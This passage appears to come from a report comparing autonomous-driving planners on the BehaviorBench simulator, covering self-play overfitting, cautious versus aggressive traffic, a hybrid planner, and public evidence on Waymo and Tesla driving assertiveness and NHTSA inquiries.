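The self-play policy comes first or second in every row, but it causes more collisions when it drives among vehicles other than copies of itself. It caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes among copies of itself, 4.0% among IDM vehicles, 4.6% among SMART vehicles and 21.2% among replayed recordings. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents, learning to rely on how those particular drivers respond.

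The collision rate didn't steadily improve with longer training. Over 100 billion steps, it stayed close to zero when the policy drove among its own copies and about ten times as high among IDM vehicles. A small collision penalty doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When the researchers trained a policy with a collision weight of 3 instead of 0.5, and with added terms for comfort and lane keeping, the gap was even wider. They credit Gigaflow's reward conditioning with narrowing it, but only with an enormous amount of training.

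The combined score can also reward aggression. In traffic replayed from recordings, PDM caused collisions in 3.1% of scenes and reached its goal in 21.2%, while the self-play policy caused collisions in 21.2% and reached its goal in 63.7%. The self-play policy scored almost twice as high as PDM despite colliding about seven times as often, because a safe car that fails to arrive gets the same zero as one that crashes. On the random scenes, where a planner seldom has to negotiate, PDM beat the self-play policy in all eight kinds of traffic.

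### Why scores fall in cautious traffic

Every planner scored lower in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. Splitting the score shows two reasons.

| Planner | Goal reached: aggressive traffic | Goal reached: cautious traffic | At-fault collisions: aggressive traffic | At-fault collisions: cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.1% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| PDM | 35.2% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
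| Self-play | 96.2% | 76.0% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| SMART | 43.1% | 26.4% | 1.7% | 15.3% |
| Hybrid | 82.4% | 67.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

PDM mostly gets stuck behind slow and yielding vehicles because it can't change lanes. The self-play policy and SMART also reach fewer goals, but they collide with other vehicles much more often. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART misjudges drivers who yield. The self-play policy may likewise act as if the car ahead will move off sooner than it does.

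The simulator may add to the advantage of aggressive traffic because it removes vehicles once they reach their goals. Aggressive drivers probably clear the road sooner, while cautious ones stay in the way. On a real road, fast drivers remain in traffic, so the advantage could be smaller.

Caution also had drawbacks when the cautious policy was the one being tested. The researchers had the three styles drive among IDM vehicles. The aggressive style collided most and reached the most goals. The cautious style reached the fewest goals and still collided more often than the normal one, which the researchers attribute to hesitation that causes dangerous encounters. The difference in collisions was small, and they trained the policy only once.

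### The hybrid planner

The hybrid lets PDM drive as long as at least one of its 15 proposals is acceptable. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over. The hybrid then simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the one with the best score.

The hybrid came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of traffic and scene set, and lost the other by 0.2 points. Among IDM vehicles in the interactive scenes, it caused collisions in 0.5% of scenes, compared with 1.7% for PDM and 4.0% for the self-play policy. It reached its goal in 66.7% of scenes, between PDM's 24.8% and the self-play policy's 80.2%. In replayed traffic, it still had at-fault collisions in 14.6% of scenes. Part of its lead may come from choosing its fallback actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula.

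Looking further ahead than one second made the hybrid worse in interactive scenes. The researchers think this is because the simulation assumes that other vehicles won't respond to the car, which makes many workable manoeuvres look blocked. An overly cautious car may therefore need better predictions rather than different reward weights.

BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, and its aggressive drivers sometimes take the wrong lane. Its three driving styles scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on a standard measure of realism, about the same as the Intelligent Driver Model (0.67) and below recorded human driving (0.80). So although its traffic is more varied than usual, it is no more humanlike. BehaviorBench also reports no error bars or repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

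### Evidence from public roads

Companies have changed how assertively their cars drive on real roads, but they publish little about how they did it. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal article (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at the robotaxi company Waymo, says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars become disruptive. One change lets a car cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. In the article, he does not attribute the changes to reward weights.

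The article's evidence of the effect is anecdotal. One passenger had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, and found that the newer cars could get round such obstacles. Other observations included an illegal U-turn and a lane change without a signal. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over 100 million driverless miles. That is enough driving to provide some evidence about rare crashes, but a single total can't show whether the cars became safer or more dangerous when they became more assertive. Testing that would require comparing crash rates, forced braking and blocked traffic on similar roads before and after the change.

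An incident can also look aggressive when the car has misunderstood the situation. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one of the incidents behind the ban involved a car that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. A human who did this would seem reckless. But the recall that followed concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where traffic is directed by hand, which suggests that the car may not have understood the roadblock.

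Tesla lets the driver choose a style. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the section of its owner's manual on a driver-assistance system that requires constant attention, lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | Description in the manual |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the traffic |
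| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often still |

An older version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* offered only three driving profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry, with Standard as the default. The default is now Sloth, as Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* reported in January 2026. The available profiles also vary by country. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven found four profiles, which did not include Mad Max.

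The manual defines the profiles by speed and lane changes, only two of the eight measures above. It doesn't specify how small a gap each profile accepts or how much braking it forces on others. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* add that more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed and that Sloth chooses lanes more conservatively than Chill. Neither source mentions reward weights, and the differences they describe could come from a speed cap and a different rule for choosing lanes.

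In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver assistance mode after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that the agency stressed that the human driver remains fully responsible. That doesn't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, a year later, the agency was reviewing a petition alleging speeding in school zones by a fleet of some 1,000 vehicles.

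The agency had also opened a wider investigation in October 2025, into red-light violations and driving on the wrong side of the road with Full Self-Driving engaged. NHTSA listed 58 reports, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, across about 2.9 million vehicles. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven with the system on. That December, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for monthly miles with the system engaged and not engaged. Comparing Mad Max with Chill would take the miles driven in each profile and the profile in use at every incident as well. Even then, a difference in crash rates might not come from the profile, because drivers who choose Mad Max may differ from the others in where they drive and how closely they supervise the car.
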